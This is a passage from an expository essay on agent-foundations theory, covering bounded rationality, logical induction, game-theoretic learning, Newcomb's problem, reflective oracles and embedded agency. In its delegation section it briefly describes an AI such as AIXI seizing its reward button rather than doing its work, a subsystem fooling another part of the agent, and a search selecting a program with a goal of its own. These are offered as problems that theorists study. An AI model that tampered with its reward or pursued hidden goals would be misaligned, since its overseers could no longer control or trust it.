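The theorem also doesn't show that a competent agent needs a utility function of its own, since someone else supplies every goal. It assumes that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is close to the maximum. If success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0, that chance is the agent's expected utility, so the agent comes close to maximising expected utility by definition. The theorem shows that no agent can do this for enough long goals without information about how the world works.

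## Whether limited agents can have a unified theory

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies however much computation an agent uses, and a box with a card for every goal and every history might not fit in the universe. Real agents have limited time, memory and computation. In the comments under *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth wrote that expected utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents, but that he doesn't expect a very clean theory of limited ones. He thinks different theories may suit different aspects of agency, and that researchers could keep finding connections between them without ever reaching one that covers everything.

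One commenter replied that a good theory of bounded agents should recover the theory of ideal agents as the agents' limits disappear. Physicists expect something similar of their theories. Einstein's laws of motion, for example, give almost the same answers as Newton's at low speeds. Wyeth answered that a clean theory of bounded agents would have to meet this condition, but that this doesn't show such a theory exists. He is right, and the commenter said the argument was never meant as a proof.

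The requirement is also too weak to identify a single theory. One agent might choose the best option except for occasional random slips, and another might choose the best of the first ten options it thinks of. Both become ideal agents as the slips get rarer or the list gets longer, but they have different limitations.

### Good enough options and best programs

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, argued that people mostly look for an option that is good enough. He called this satisficing. Someone selling a house might set a price she would be happy with and accept the first offer that reaches it. She isn't trying to maximise anything, and she lowers her target if good offers turn out to be rare.

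Her rule can still be the best one. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and waiting for an offer costs her £2,000. If she holds out for £280,000, one offer in five is acceptable, so on average she waits for five offers and spends £10,000. Her average sale price is £290,000, which leaves her with £280,000, and no other target does better. But to find this target she has to know the range of offers and solve an optimisation problem, which satisficing is meant to avoid. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) say that Simon's approach describes real decision-makers but produced no general account of how bounded agents should choose.

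The statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent choosing what to do should take into account the time and effort of thinking. A chess player would then stop thinking once another second of thought was no longer worth the time. But working out when to stop also takes time, and can be harder than choosing the move.

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs

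the program, among all those its machine can run, with the highest expected utility in the environments it will face

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those does best under tournament rules, so a bounded-optimal chess program must exist, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

It is possible to find the best program in simpler cases, such as a machine that has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest procedure. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, it should use the 5-second procedure, which is worth 0.25 on average. The slowest is worth only 0.21,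 because it has just a 30% chance of finishing before the letter arrives.

A machine that doesn't know its deadlines can run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on, and use the best answer it has when time runs out. On a computer four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadlines. The speed is doubled once because the machine may have to finish a program for a deadline almost twice as long as the real one, and again to allow time for the earlier programs, which together take less time than the last.

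Bounded optimality is a clean definition, and it gives the ideal agent when the machine is so fast that thinking takes no time. But the best program changes with the machine and the deadlines, so we learn little from the definition about what bounded agents have in common. Russell and Subramanian agree with Dennett that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating", which fits Wyeth's expectation well.

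Limited agents can also cooperate where ideal agents would not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If ideal players know how many rounds they will play, they defect throughout in every equilibrium. They will defect in the last round anyway, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players with limited memory have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, roughly because they have no memory left to count the rounds.

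Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's resource-rational analysis applies bounded optimality to the human mind. They look for the mental procedure that gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes, then check whether people behave as if they use it. Suppose someone compares two options by imagining what might happen, and each outcome she imagines favours the better option 70% of the time. If she goes by the majority of three, she is right 78% of the time. But if imagining each outcome takes a second and acting on the choice takes another, she makes 21 correct choices a minute by imagining one outcome each time, and only about 12 by imagining three. A quicker, less accurate procedure can therefore be the better one when thinking is slow. The weakness of the method is that the researcher decides which procedures the mind can run and how heavily to count effort, and with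 enough freedom over these she could make almost any habit look optimal.

### Paying for information

In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a measure of attention that doesn't depend on the details of a procedure. In his theory of rational inattention, an agent can learn about the world in any way it likes but can take in only so much information, which has the same effect as paying a price for it. The agent maximises

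expected utility − λ × I(state; action)

where I is the mutual information between the state of the world and the agent's action, and λ is the price of a unit of information.

Suppose the chance of rain is 40%, the walker has her original utilities, and acquiring each unit of information (about 1.44 bits) lowers her utility by 5. Her best policy is to glance carelessly at the sky, then carry the umbrella on 90% of wet days and 55% of dry ones. If acquiring a unit lowers her utility by more than about 11, she stops looking and always carries the umbrella.

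### One formula in several fields

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that rationally inattentive agents follow a version of a formula that also appears in several other theories. In its simplest form it is

P(action) = e^(β × utility of that action) / sum over all actions of e^(β × utility)

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one with a probability of 50% when β is 0, 88% when β is 2, and over 99% when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the agent approaches an ideal maximiser.

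Game theorists derive the formula by assuming that players make mistakes. In the quantal response equilibrium that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player misjudges the value of every action by a random amount and picks the action that seems best, while allowing for the other players' mistakes. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the formula holds exactly. In Chicken, when β is 2, Ann and Ben each swerve about 60% of the time, which is more than the 50% of a coin toss but less than the two-thirds of their third Nash equilibrium. Other error distributions give other formulas, and a theorist who can choose any distribution can fit any pattern of play in a single game.

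Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) derive the formula from the effort of deciding. Their agent starts with a default policy, such as choosing at random, and pays for moving away from it. It maximises

expected utility − (1/β) × sum over actions of P(action) × ln[P(action) / default(action)]

This equals a constant minus 1/β times a similar sum, in which the formula's probabilities, each weighted by the default, replace the default probabilities. The new sum is never negative and is zero only when the agent's probabilities match the weighted formula, so matching it is the best the agent can do. With utilities of 1 and 0, a random default and a β of 2, choosing the better action 88% of the time scores about 0.72 after subtracting the penalty for departing from the default. Always choosing it scores 0.65, and choosing at random scores 0.5.

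In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, designers add a bonus for unpredictability to a program's reward, usually to keep it exploring. For a single choice, this is Ortega and Braun's problem with a random default, apart from a constant. Over many steps, an action's utility must also include future rewards and bonuses, which a modified Bellman equation accounts for. Garrido-Merchán pairs this equation with quantal response equilibrium. Hedge's weights also have the same form, with η in place of β and the negative of an option's total loss as its utility.

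Some of these links are theorems. For a single choice, Ortega and Braun's agent, the maximum-entropy learner and Hedge all solve the same optimisation problem, so on Garrido-Merchán's scale they are linked by identity. Rational inattention reduces to Ortega and Braun's problem because, in each state of the world, the agent behaves as if its default were the overall frequency with which it takes each action. The inattentive walker carries her umbrella on most days, which raises her chance of carrying it on a dry day to 55%, compared with 35% under the simplest version of the formula.

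The link with quantal response is weaker, because the two theories attribute the same choice frequencies to different causes and make different predictions when the options change. Suppose a walker finds carrying an umbrella and going without equally good, so she goes without half the time. She is then offered a second, identical umbrella. If she misjudges each option independently, an umbrella now has two chances to look best, and she goes without only a third of the time. A rationally inattentive walker would treat the two umbrellas as one option and still go without half the time.

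The formula also has a problem that matters more for a general theory of bounded agents. It penalizes only the use of information, even when a choice requires little information and a great deal of computation. Suppose a bet depends on the 10^100th binary digit of π. Probably no computer could work out this digit, but Ortega and Braun's agent needs only one bit of information to move from a coin toss to the right answer, so the penalty is small. In Sims's theory there is no penalty, because the digit is the same in every state of the world and there is nothing to learn.

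### Uncertainty about mathematics

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow any uncertainty about that digit. A Bayesian must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of anything that implies it, and every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2. So if the digit is 1, she must be as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can have such doubts. Its probabilities serve as prices in a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day a slow process publishes more proofs, and traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit, where an outcome is possible if the proofs published so far haven't ruled it out.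 The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit the market, where a trader is efficient if the number of steps in its calculations on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

Logical induction weakens the old requirement that nobody should be able to sell a person a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A logical inductor may pay 60 cents for a bet on a statement and 60 cents for a bet on its denial, as long as no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from such errors.

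One can often prove a guarantee by describing a trader who would profit if it failed. Suppose the price of a share in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader who never held more than one share could buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, making 20 cents each time without risking more than 40. The price must therefore settle. Similarly, if there is no efficient way to predict distant decimal digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

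Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build such a reasoner. Their program lists every efficient trader, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one trader, with less weight on those later in the list. Each day it finds prices at which this combined trader can make at most a tiny profit.

*Logical Induction* (2016) concedes that its program is impractical. The program wastes computation, doesn't decide what to think about, and has guarantees that apply only in the long run. The paper also proves that no program can calculate how long every provable statement will take to get close to its final price of $1. Such a program could be used to determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no algorithm can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner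 can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires.

### From beliefs to choices

An agent might use a logical inductor's probabilities to maximise expected utility, but it would then need to know what would happen if it took actions it isn't going to take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this by using only the rewards the agent actually receives. The agent faces an endless series of choices and considers a list of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own choice and estimates the reward.

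The agent must meet two conditions. First, in the long run, the rewards it estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must have a reason to reject it. The agent must keep testing the hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and the rewards in these tests must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

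Suppose the agent can choose in each round between a sure payment x, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of π is 1. The hypothesis "take the payment" has a promised reward of x, which the payment always delivers. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, so it must eventually estimate its reward to be at least x. The hypothesis "take the bet" could have a promised reward of 0.49, and if nobody can predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average. The same argument applies to 0.499 and to any other number below 0.5, so the agent's estimate must approach at least 0.5. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must actually earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. To do that, it must take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5, apart from a vanishing share of mistakes.

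Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but it can't bid more than it owns. The winner chooses for the agent, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the π bet loses about 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent loses less and less reward to these tests on average.

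This agent maximises expected utility when that is feasible, and a logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit, so both theories do roughly what Wyeth's critic wanted. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the two theories also resemble bounded optimality and low-regret learning, because all four define rationality relative to a limited set of rivals. The rivals are traders for a logical inductor, hypotheses for their own agent, and programs for Russell and Subramanian's boundedly optimal agent. This shared approach seems a better sign of a common theory than the exponential formula, since it covers limits on computation as well as information.

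However, the theories disagree about what it means to do well against these rivals. Oesterheld and colleagues don't require low regret, because an agent sometimes has to earn less to achieve it. Their own condition allows many outcomes in games. In Chicken, a driver who swerves is sure of a payoff of at least 2. Two agents that meet the condition can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than 2, including both swerving every time, which is not even a correlated equilibrium. Except in trivial cases, an agent that meets the condition for every hypothesis computable within some time limit must itself take longer than that limit.

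### What hardness results rule out

Wyeth said his doubts about an elegant, complete theory come partly from theoretical computer science. He didn't list particular results, but several are relevant.

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems from the 1990s, some of them proved with William Macready, show that all methods of learning or search do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If every pattern of wet and dry days is equally likely, a forecaster can learn nothing about tomorrow from the past, and every method of forecasting is right half the time on average. So no method is best without any assumptions about the world. But this is weak evidence against a theory of bounded agents, because nobody has to treat all patterns as equally likely, and Solomonoff's prior doesn't.

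Results about particular tasks are more troubling. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou announced a proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as a large class of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended this to two-player games. If bounded players can't find an equilibrium, a theory that predicts they will play one describes them poorly. But a computer can efficiently find a correlated equilibrium from a table of payoffs, so these results may only show which kind of equilibrium a theory of bounded players should use.

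Planning is also hard when an agent can't see everything. Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that even planning over a limited number of steps is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues later proved that no efficient method can solve every case in which two robots share a reward but have separate sensors.

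These results weaken some of the links between fields, such as Åström's theorem about the hidden weather. Garrido-Merchán surveys such results partly to separate the reductions that make a problem easier from those that only restate it in other terms. Two descriptions can therefore be interchangeable for an ideal agent even though only one is useful to a bounded agent.

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search method that is optimal in a sense. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, and runs every possible program at once, giving shorter programs more time. If the best program is 100 bits long, the search takes at most about 2^100 times as long as that program would alone. The method still counts as optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and computer scientists often ignore such constants. But if the best program takes one second, the search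 could take about three trillion times the age of the universe. Marcus Hutter later reduced the factor to 5 for a wide range of problems, but his method adds a fixed running time that can be just as impractically long. Wyeth counts both methods, along with logical induction, among the reasonably good concepts researchers already have for self-improving agents, but says that systems built from such theory tend to be less practical than cruder machine learning.

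Oesterheld and colleagues say that a theory "cannot exist" if it has to tell us the best way to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer, whatever the problem. Russell and Subramanian's definition is consistent with this. There is a best program for a given machine and range of problems, but knowing that it exists doesn't give us a general way to find it.

The hardness results concern worst cases, and most problems agents face have some structure that agents can exploit. A theory of bounded agents could therefore still explain which methods suit which kinds of structure, and provide one standard for judging them all. Benson-Tilsen agreed with Wyeth that an elegant and complete theory is unlikely, but said this has little bearing on whether the important parts can be greatly simplified. Wyeth is probably right that no single procedure describes how limited agents should think.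 His critics have a better case for a single standard, though the existing candidates still conflict over regret and allow almost anything in games.

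## Whether the theory survives when the agent is part of its world

Russell and Subramanian limit what an agent can compute, but they still assume that nothing in the environment can read, copy or damage its program. The older theories assume this too, since in them the agent and the world affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations. Real agents have no such protection. Rain can smudge the card by the walker's door, and a burglar can read it to find out what she will do.

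In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he interacts with only through the controller and the screen. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, which may contain copies of her, and she is made of parts that she or others can alter. Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand Alexei, because AIXI describes him well, but they find Emmy confusing. They divide the confusion into four overlapping problems, about choice, world models, delegation and subsystems.

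### Four ways to fail

To choose the best action, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one, which is hard if it can also predict its own choice. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and its only goal is to get more money. It knows its own code, and before choosing it searches for a proof of this statement:

if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

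There is a proof. If the statement were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the program wouldn't take the $10, and logicians count "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false. So one can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that any statement for which one can prove this is itself provable. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

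One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns the consequences from experience. This often works, but *Embedded Agency* gives a case where it doesn't. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can tell what sort of person she is. She might get away with a single random theft, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but the interviewer wouldn't hire her if she had a settled habit of stealing. The results of random thefts would therefore mislead her about the results of deliberate ones.

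An agent smaller than its world may have no true hypothesis about it, which is a problem for world models. Suppose the walker considers only two hypotheses, that it rains on one day in three or on two days in three, when in fact each day has an even chance of rain. Each wet day doubles the odds of the rainier hypothesis and each dry day halves them. Once there have been ten more wet days than dry ones, she is over 99.9% sure of the rainier hypothesis. Later, enough dry days will make her just as sure of the other one, and she will keep switching between the two forever.

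An agent must also be able to delegate, if only to its own future self. Suppose a program has to press a button once, on any day. It could leave the button alone today because tomorrow's version will press it. If it relies on tomorrow's version without a reason, it will do the same every day and never press the button. But it can't justify this reliance by proving that its own proofs are always right, because by Löb's theorem only an inconsistent reasoner could prove that.

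Delegating to a more capable agent is harder still. If AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it for good work, it can get more reward by seizing the button than by working. Daniel Dewey proposes scoring each plan by the current reward rule, so that a plan to seize the button scores badly. This removes the incentive, but someone still has to write the right rule.

Finally, the parts of an agent can work against each other. Suppose one part forms beliefs and another chooses actions to make those beliefs as favourable as possible. If the part that acts is much more capable, fooling the other part may be easier than improving the world. Designers can also create a conflict by accident when they search many programs for one that performs well and select one that has a goal of its own.

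### Best acts, best policies and best things to build

Wyeth ranks theories of choice by how much they simplify. An action theory identifies the best act and treats the agent's inner workings as separate from the world. A policy theory identifies the best policy when others may be able to read it. An agent theory is about the best agent to build, given that it will be a physical object.

Action theory and policy theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor sets out two boxes, a clear one containing $1,000 and a closed one. She has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the walker would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted the walker would take both.

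| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under an action theory, the walker treats the contents as settled. Whatever the chance that the closed box is full, taking both gets her $1,000 more. Under a policy theory, she takes into account that the predictor has responded to her policy. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected winnings are

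one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Taking one box is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Both theories maximise expected value and use the same payoff table, but they disagree about whether the probability of a full box should depend on what the walker does. Savage avoided the question by assuming that the act doesn't affect the state.

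The two kinds of theory can disagree even without such an extraordinary predictor. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing, so that is the best act. But if Bob can work out that her policy is to show low cards, he will take a hidden card to be high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If her policy is never to show her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents.

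Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Alice should do what she would have committed to before seeing the card. This requires her earlier self to have foreseen every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

Wyeth would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because he thinks there is about a 50% chance that he is a simulation the predictor is running to make her prediction. In that case, his choice causes the real box to be full or empty. If he cares about what his real self wins, taking one box gains an expected $500,000 and costs an expected $500, so even an action theory recommends it. If he knew he wasn't in a simulation, he would take both boxes. But he would still build an agent to take one box if the world contained many such predictors.

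He doubts that agent theory has a general solution, because the best thing to build depends on what the world rewards. A different predictor might pay agents that take both boxes, or agents with a particular arrangement of neurons. If a flood is coming, he points out, the best thing to build might be a boat, which isn't intelligent at all. He therefore recommends starting with action theory and correcting its assumptions where they fail. He admits he may be biased, because he worries that building safe AI is hopeless if he is wrong.

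This advice seems sensible for engineering, but it leaves a gap in the theory. A designer has to understand something about agents that are part of their world to know when the assumptions will fail.

### Learning about other learners

Game theorists faced part of this problem long before the term "embedded agent" existed, because each player's world contains other players who are just as complicated. In 1995, Aumann and Brandenburger worked out what players need to know about one another's beliefs to reach an equilibrium, but not how they could learn it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that players can get close to an equilibrium by learning from repeated play.

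In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players repeat the same game forever. Each knows her own payoffs, sees what the others do, and always plays a best response to her beliefs. Suppose those beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. Then play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing only her own strategy.

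A grain is enough because Bayes' rule limits the extra surprise Ann faces from not knowing Ben's actual strategy. If she starts by giving that strategy a probability of one in a thousand, her total surprise is at most about 10 bits more than if she had known it from the start, however long they play. Her forecasts therefore become accurate. Once Ben's forecasts are accurate too, each is playing the best reply to a nearly correct forecast of the other.

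A simple case is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cooperates until a chosen round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Suppose Ann is patient and thinks that Ben will first defect in round 10. Her best reply is to defect from round 9, which is another strategy of the same kind. Whatever Ann believes about Ben's chosen round, she has a best reply that Ben has already considered.

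When learners consider a richer set of strategies, their own strategies tend to fall outside it. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies, and Ann wants to be able to learn any program that Ben might be running. No program can do this, because another program can always run a copy of it and do the opposite of what it predicts. So a strategy that lets Ann do this can't be a program, and if Ben considers only programs, he has left out her actual strategy. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, adding her strategy to his list doesn't end the problem, because his best reply may then be a strategy missing from her list, and so on.

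In 1997 John Nachbar showed that the difficulty isn't specific to programs. For games like matching pennies, he proved that no set of policies can meet four conditions at once:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- Making a simple change to a policy, such as swapping heads and tails, gives another policy in the set.
- For every randomised policy in the set, some deterministic one makes only moves that the randomised policy makes with at least some minimum probability.
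- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

To see why these conflict, suppose Ann wins when the pennies match and her best reply is deterministic. Ben sees the same history of play, so he could follow a policy that always does the opposite of hers. That policy is a simple variation on Ann's, so it must also be in the set, and Ann must be able to learn to predict it. But if she learned to predict it, she would match Ben's pennies, and under this policy the pennies never match.

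### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way round this in 2015 by imagining a "reflective oracle", a device that any program can consult about any program, including those that consult the oracle. Each query asks whether a program's probability of outputting heads is greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

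A program could query an oracle about whether the program is more than 50% likely to output heads, then output tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes at random half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 50%, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

Players can also use the oracle to find best replies. Suppose Ann expects a payoff of 0.6 from heads and 0.5 from tails. She writes a program that outputs heads with probability (1 + 0.6 − 0.5) / 2, or 0.55, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. The oracle answers yes, so she plays heads. If the two payoffs were equal, the oracle could answer at random and either choice would be a best reply. A program that can use the oracle can therefore compute Ann's best reply. If she and Ben consider all policies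 that such programs can compute, each has a grain of truth about the other.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this construction in 2016 for players who don't know what game they are in and who explore by Thompson sampling. They suggested that it would also meet Kalai and Lehrer's original conditions but didn't prove it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues proved it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). In a repeated game with known, computable payoffs, ordinary Bayesian players who don't deliberately explore will come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care almost entirely about the current round, they end up playing heads about half the time.

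For unknown games, the theorem covers a single endless game as well as repeated games. If the players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each plays a nearly best response approaches 100%, even if they didn't know at the start that other players existed.

Nachbar's result still holds, but the new set of policies violates his third condition. For some randomised policies in the set, every deterministic policy in the set eventually makes a move that the randomised policy would never make.

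No program can compute these strategies. They are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but nobody can generally tell how close the latest guess is. Nobody has shown that the exact version of AIXI is even limit-computable.

The players must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit people with a common culture or the parts of a single mind. This assumption matters because the shared oracle provides some of the coordination that equilibrium theorists wanted to explain. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that learning fails in games like matching pennies if each payoff is shifted by a small random amount from a continuous range. It fails because players randomise only when two actions are exactly equal in value, and the shift almost always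 prevents this. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because they allow only payoffs that a program can describe, and because the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until their options are equal in value.

### Designing the agent from outside

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more drastic change in 2012, which they called space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme form, the whole universe is a computation on a tape, and the agent is a collection of bits on that tape. The agent has no protected channel for actions and observations, and the rest of the computation can overwrite it. The best agent is

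the string of at most L bits that gives the highest expected utility when placed on the tape

If L is 20, there are about two million strings to compare. This resembles bounded optimality, except that Russell and Subramanian keep the machine separate from the environment.

The definition covers every way the world could interfere with an agent, but it doesn't help find a good agent. *Embedded Agency* objects that a superintelligent designer chooses the string while thinking about the universe from outside, so the dualism has only moved to the designer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The best string for one kind of universe could be useless in another, and Wyeth has the same worry about agent theory in general.

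### Hypotheses that leave most of the world out

With a reflective oracle, the agent's hypotheses include the truth again. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, a hypothesis can instead leave most of the world undescribed. Suppose it never rains on Sundays, but the weather on other days is too complicated for the walker to model. A Bayesian walker would need probabilities for those days too, and all her hypotheses about them might be false. Infra-Bayesianism lets her hypothesize only that it never rains on Sundays. This hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which Sundays are dry, and the true distribution only has to be in that set. She then picks the policy with the best worst case, as in maxmin expected utility.

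Maxmin agents had trouble with learning. In Ellsberg's example, an agent who had bet on "black or yellow" and then learned that the ball wasn't yellow would pay £1 to switch to red. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by keeping track of what the agent would have won in the cases she has ruled out. Let b be the original probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If she keeps her bet, her total is

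100 × b + 100 × (2/3 − b) = 66⅔

where the second term is what she would have won with a yellow ball. This is the same for every b. If she switches, the worst case is b = 2/3, which gives a total of only about 32. She therefore keeps her bet, and no longer has to act against her preferences to do so.

The same theory can handle a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy and Appel treat each possible prediction as a separate world and assign an enormous reward to any history in which the prediction is wrong. An agent that considers only the worst case therefore never counts on the predictor being wrong. Its worst case is $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

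Infra-Bayesian agents can learn to get close to the best worst-case guarantee that the true hypothesis allows, at least in worlds without irreversible mistakes. Wyeth isn't sure he agrees with judging policies by their worst case. Doing so can also leave the agent with no basis for choosing between policies, because if a hypothesis rules out so little that every policy might end in disaster, all policies have the same worst case.

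Kosoy's "infra-Bayesian physicalism" of 2021 goes further and removes the special channel for observations. A hypothesis describes the physical world and which programs are running in it, and the agent locates itself by looking for its own program. In that version, a technical condition prevents the agent from preferring that any given computation not run, which seems a serious drawback.

### Versions of AIXI that predict themselves

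The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations, using one universal prior for both. Wyeth and Hutter call this version "joint AIXI" and tried to prove that it fails, as researchers had often assumed. They tested its predictor on an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward.

The predictor can fail to learn even this. For some infinite series of actions, it never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action, and the probability it gives to the whole correct series of rewards falls to zero. Hutter's original predictor, which takes the actions as given from outside, keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. The failure is a grain-of-truth problem that arises without any other player, because AIXI is harder to compute than anything in its prior and so its hypotheses don't include its own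 behaviour.

This result is limited because an adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if the predictor's probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to one, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. It is an open question whether this works when the environment is random.

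*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses self-prediction to get new behaviour. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain them, so an agent's own action can be evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks her copy will make the same choice as she does with probability s, then

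cooperating is worth 3s, and defecting is worth s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 3s

She should cooperate if s is above two-thirds. A game theorist would hold the copy's action fixed, just as an action theorist holds the contents of the boxes fixed, and conclude that defecting is always better.

An agent whose prior favours short programs can expect the inhabitants of its universe to resemble each other without making a special assumption. A program for a universe with two copies of a 100-bit agent has to include those 100 bits only once, while one for a universe with two unrelated 100-bit agents needs about 200.

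If the truth is among their hypotheses, these agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs about the universe and itself. The paper constructs a predictor that meets this condition, as an alternative to the reflective oracle. But an agent can accurately predict what happens without accurately predicting what would have happened if it had acted differently. Two copies that always defect may never find out that if one had cooperated, the other would have too. The paper needs further conditions to prove that the agents converge to an equilibrium based on their real similarities.

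### Missing concepts, or known ones under extension?

The grain-of-truth problem looks like a case of ignorance rather than confusion, because Kalai and Lehrer could state exactly what they wanted over twenty years before anyone found it. The inventors of the reflective oracle built it from probability, computability and a fixed-point argument like the one Nash used for equilibrium, though one could still call it a missing concept. Infra-Bayesianism likewise extends Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. These results are good evidence for Wyeth's view that the existing fields have powerful concepts, and he helped to produce some of them.

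So far, his critics have the better case on choice. The program should obviously take the $10, but there is no agreed definition of what would happen if an agent did something it provably won't do. *Embedded Agency* considers the reply that such questions are only about how we describe the agent. When we ask how a different program would have done, we have already separated the agent from the world so that we can replace it. The program has to decide from inside the world, where nobody has made that separation for it. People do this easily, which needs explaining, but it isn't clear what calculation would explain it.

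Delegation has a similar problem. The theorems about players who learn to predict one another don't define what it would mean for a more capable successor to respect a confused predecessor's goals. This question is close to corrigibility, which Wyeth lists among the things he is confused about.

None of the successful extensions applies to bounded agents either. Players with a reflective oracle have unlimited time to think, whereas Emmy is limited because she is a small part of her world. Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computation as the main weakness of AIXI with a reflective oracle, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would improve itself.
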